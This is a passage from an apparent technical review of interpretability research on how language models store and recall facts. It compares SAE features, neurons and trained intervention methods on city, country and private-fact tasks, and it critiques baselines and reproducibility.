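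| Units copied | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75% | 57% | 62% | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| Selected coordinates | 66% | 53% | 54% | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 49% | 53% | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected principal components | 63% | 47% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 53% |
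| Whole vector | 48% | 49% | 45% | 53% | 47% | 47% |

For a city's country in Gemma, carefully chosen SAE features worked no better than copying the whole vector, which can't separate one fact from another. In the best layer, the SAE features scored 56%, the whole vector 57%, and the vector's coordinates 65%. Continents were easier, perhaps because there are so few.

These results are evidence against SAE features but not evidence for MLP neurons, which neither study tested. Both studies tested residual-stream coordinates, which, unlike MLP neurons, aren't a privileged basis. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Geiger worked on both and helped develop DAS.

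Trained methods have improved since. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two new methods from one team that extend DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama, the simpler one averaged 84% for continents, 70% for countries and 72% for languages. Nobody entered a new SAE method. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find a variable that isn't in the model, because training on the desired answers lets the method learn the variable itself. A high score for such a method is therefore weaker evidence about the model than the same score for an SAE, which learns its features without seeing the questions.

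The large drops in *The Knowledge Microscope* are compatible with these failures. Removing a feature that represents Paris can damage the model's recall of every fact about the city, even if that feature is useless for changing only which country the model places Paris in.

### Groups of features for countries and relations

A dictionary needn't have a feature for "the capital of Nigeria" if the model can combine something for Nigeria with something for capitals. Deng and colleagues looked for such parts in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features at every layer. They built a graph for each prompt:

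1. At every token and layer, keep the five most active features.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, along with any left without links.
4. Treat each connected group of features as a candidate module.

The links are weak evidence by themselves, because any two features that fire only on a prompt's single mention of "China" have a correlation of 1. Stronger evidence that a module represents something comes from changing it and observing the effect on the model's output.

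The researchers tested three facts about each of ten countries: the capital, the currency and the language. The model normally gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. When they set the China module to zero, the top answers became Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). The model still named a capital, but of the wrong country, much as it named another state's capital when researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons in the Dallas circuit. When they removed the capital module instead, "the" came first at 12%, followed by "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", each below 7%.

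They then suppressed modules for concepts in the prompt and amplified others in their place. When they asked for China's language but replaced the China module with Nigeria's, the model output "English" with a probability of 71%. When they kept the China module but replaced the language module with the capital module, it output "Beijing" with a probability of 96%. When they asked for China's currency but replaced both modules with those for Nigeria and capitals, it output "Abuja" with a probability of 70%.

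The Abuja answer is the best evidence in this literature that a graph of features can lead to a stored fact. The prompt mentions neither Nigeria nor capitals, so the connection to Abuja must have come from the model. The researchers defined each country's module as the features that its three prompts had in common, which would have excluded a feature for Abuja that appeared only when they asked for the capital. The fact therefore seems to arise when the rest of the model combines the two modules, so the graph contains both modules but no node or link for the fact.

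The method worked much better for facts about countries than for verbs:

| Task | Replace the concept | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes, such as past tense or synonym | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Reconstruction error could explain the drops in answer probability, such as for "yuan", but it can't explain these successes, because it wouldn't make the model answer "Abuja". Prompt wording is also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers found the modules with one template and tested them with another.

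Most of the effect came from single features. When the researchers used only the most influential feature of each kind, they succeeded 83% of the time for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both. Using groups of features raised these rates by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Country modules mostly start at the first layer. China's spans nearly the whole model, while Nigeria's lies in the early and middle layers. Modules for relations, such as "capital", lie mainly in the last quarter to half of the model. The early start for countries is unsurprising, because the model receives the country's name as a token and an SAE can find it before the model has recalled anything. The later position of relations is more informative. It means that a graph of only layers 20 and 21, like the one built from the biology textbook, might include "capital" but leave out some of the concepts that the model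 combines with it.

The labels on these modules were often wrong. None of the modules for Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain. Some modules for the word "beautiful" had features described as about Scotland, and some for translation languages had features described as about programming. Someone searching the graph for "Spain" would have found nothing, even though the modules worked.

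Deng and colleagues chose the modules by hand, with different rules for different tasks, and tuned how strongly to amplify them. Removing country modules left the model's answers to other questions about countries and verbs intact but lowered its accuracy on translations to 93%. Removing verb modules lowered accuracy more, to 73% on countries and 64% on translations. The facts were few and well known. The main baseline was single features, not neurons, so it is still an open question whether groups of neurons would allow the same combinations.

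### Recognising a name without giving the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a named entity, such as an athlete or a film. These features affect whether the chat model refuses to answer, even though the researchers trained the SAEs on the base model. The features also disrupt the attention heads that usually carry information about the entity to the end of the prompt.

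A "known athlete" feature could link to thousands of names in a graph without containing anyone's sport or team. Its links would indicate which names the model has stored facts about, which could help a researcher interpret gaps in the graph. If the feature for an unknown name fires on an obscure footballer, a missing link to his club probably means that the model hasn't stored the fact, rather than that the dictionary failed to capture it. The "known athlete" feature is less useful for checking an answer, because it can fire on a name even when the model's facts about that person are wrong.

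### Erasing facts from the weights

Steering changes a model's answers only during the intervention, so changing what the model has stored requires editing its weights. Chen and colleagues taught Gemma 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's phone number, in six wordings each, and then tried to erase them with two kinds of edit. The neuron version set all the output weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The feature version used the SAE to choose individual entries in the same weight matrices and set only those to zero.

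| Result after erasure | 2B: features | 2B: neurons | 9B: features | 9B: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the private question | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails the question in other words | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

The second row shows the largest advantage for features. After the neuron edit, the smaller model still gave out the private information in 75% of reworded questions, so the edit had mostly blocked a particular wording. The last row is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the accuracy before erasure. After the neuron edit, the same model failed 81% of unrelated questions but only 25% of reworded private ones, which is strange because the edit targeted the private facts. The model may have been unable to answer many of the unrelated questions even before the edit.

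The description of the feature edit is also incomplete. As written, it uses a feature's number in the dictionary as a row number in the weight matrix, but the numbering is arbitrary, and the dictionary has 36,864 features while Gemma 2 2B's matrix has 2,304 rows. The paper also reports using residual-stream features for erasure, but lists among its limitations that the method doesn't work on them. Until someone reproduces the edit from working code, it is hard to tell how much of the result depends on the features.

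Success would still not show where Gemma stores facts from pretraining, because it had only just learned the tested facts through fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the place where researchers locate a fact may differ from the place that most influences it. Their method can only erase facts, and they expect replacing one fact with another to need further research. Work on neurons offers some evidence about replacement, such as LARQL's insertion of a capital for Atlantis, but nobody appears to have tried both kinds of edit on the same facts.

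### Scores that a constant guess can match

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026), a self-published pilot study of the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, shows that a test of stored facts can easily mislead. The study tried to read facts, such as a person's native language, from the model's activations. It accepted a proposed fact only if at least two independent chains of other facts in an existing knowledge graph supported it. The graph's native-language links were hidden during this check. All 55 accepted native languages were correct.

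The study then proposed "French" for everyone. The same check accepted this guess 63 times, and 88.9% of the accepted guesses were correct. A constant guess uses no information from the model, so most of the apparent success had come from how common French was and, probably, from the knowledge graph, which would mainly accept the guess for people with French connections. The study withdrew its perfect score. It still found a smaller effect after excluding the most common answers. The check accepted 696 facts, compared with 32 when the study used the wrong person's activations and one when it used a random direction. Outside sources covered only 107 of a sample of 400, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct.

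Its attempts to interpret single units failed similar checks. An SAE seemed to have 41 features that reliably matched a category in the knowledge graph, but 23 random directions also matched under the same rules. Under stricter rules, both counts fell to zero. The SAE had only about eight usable activations per feature, so this result reflects a lack of data more than a general fault in SAEs.

The neuron result applies more directly to tools such as LARQL. The study searched about 396,000 neurons for ones whose output vectors promoted particular programming idioms, and found a convincing match for all 13. However, it first compared these matches with only 500 random directions. When it searched as many random directions as neurons, the neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions. LARQL's index of Gemma is nearly as large, so the neuron that best fits "France → Paris"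 should be compared with the best fit from a similar number of random vectors.

The other experiments could use the same kind of check. Chen and colleagues could use the same reconstruction but remove equally active features unrelated to the fact. Deng and colleagues could amplify modules for random countries and count how often the model answers "English". The model is much more likely to give that answer by accident than "Abuja", because the question is written in English.
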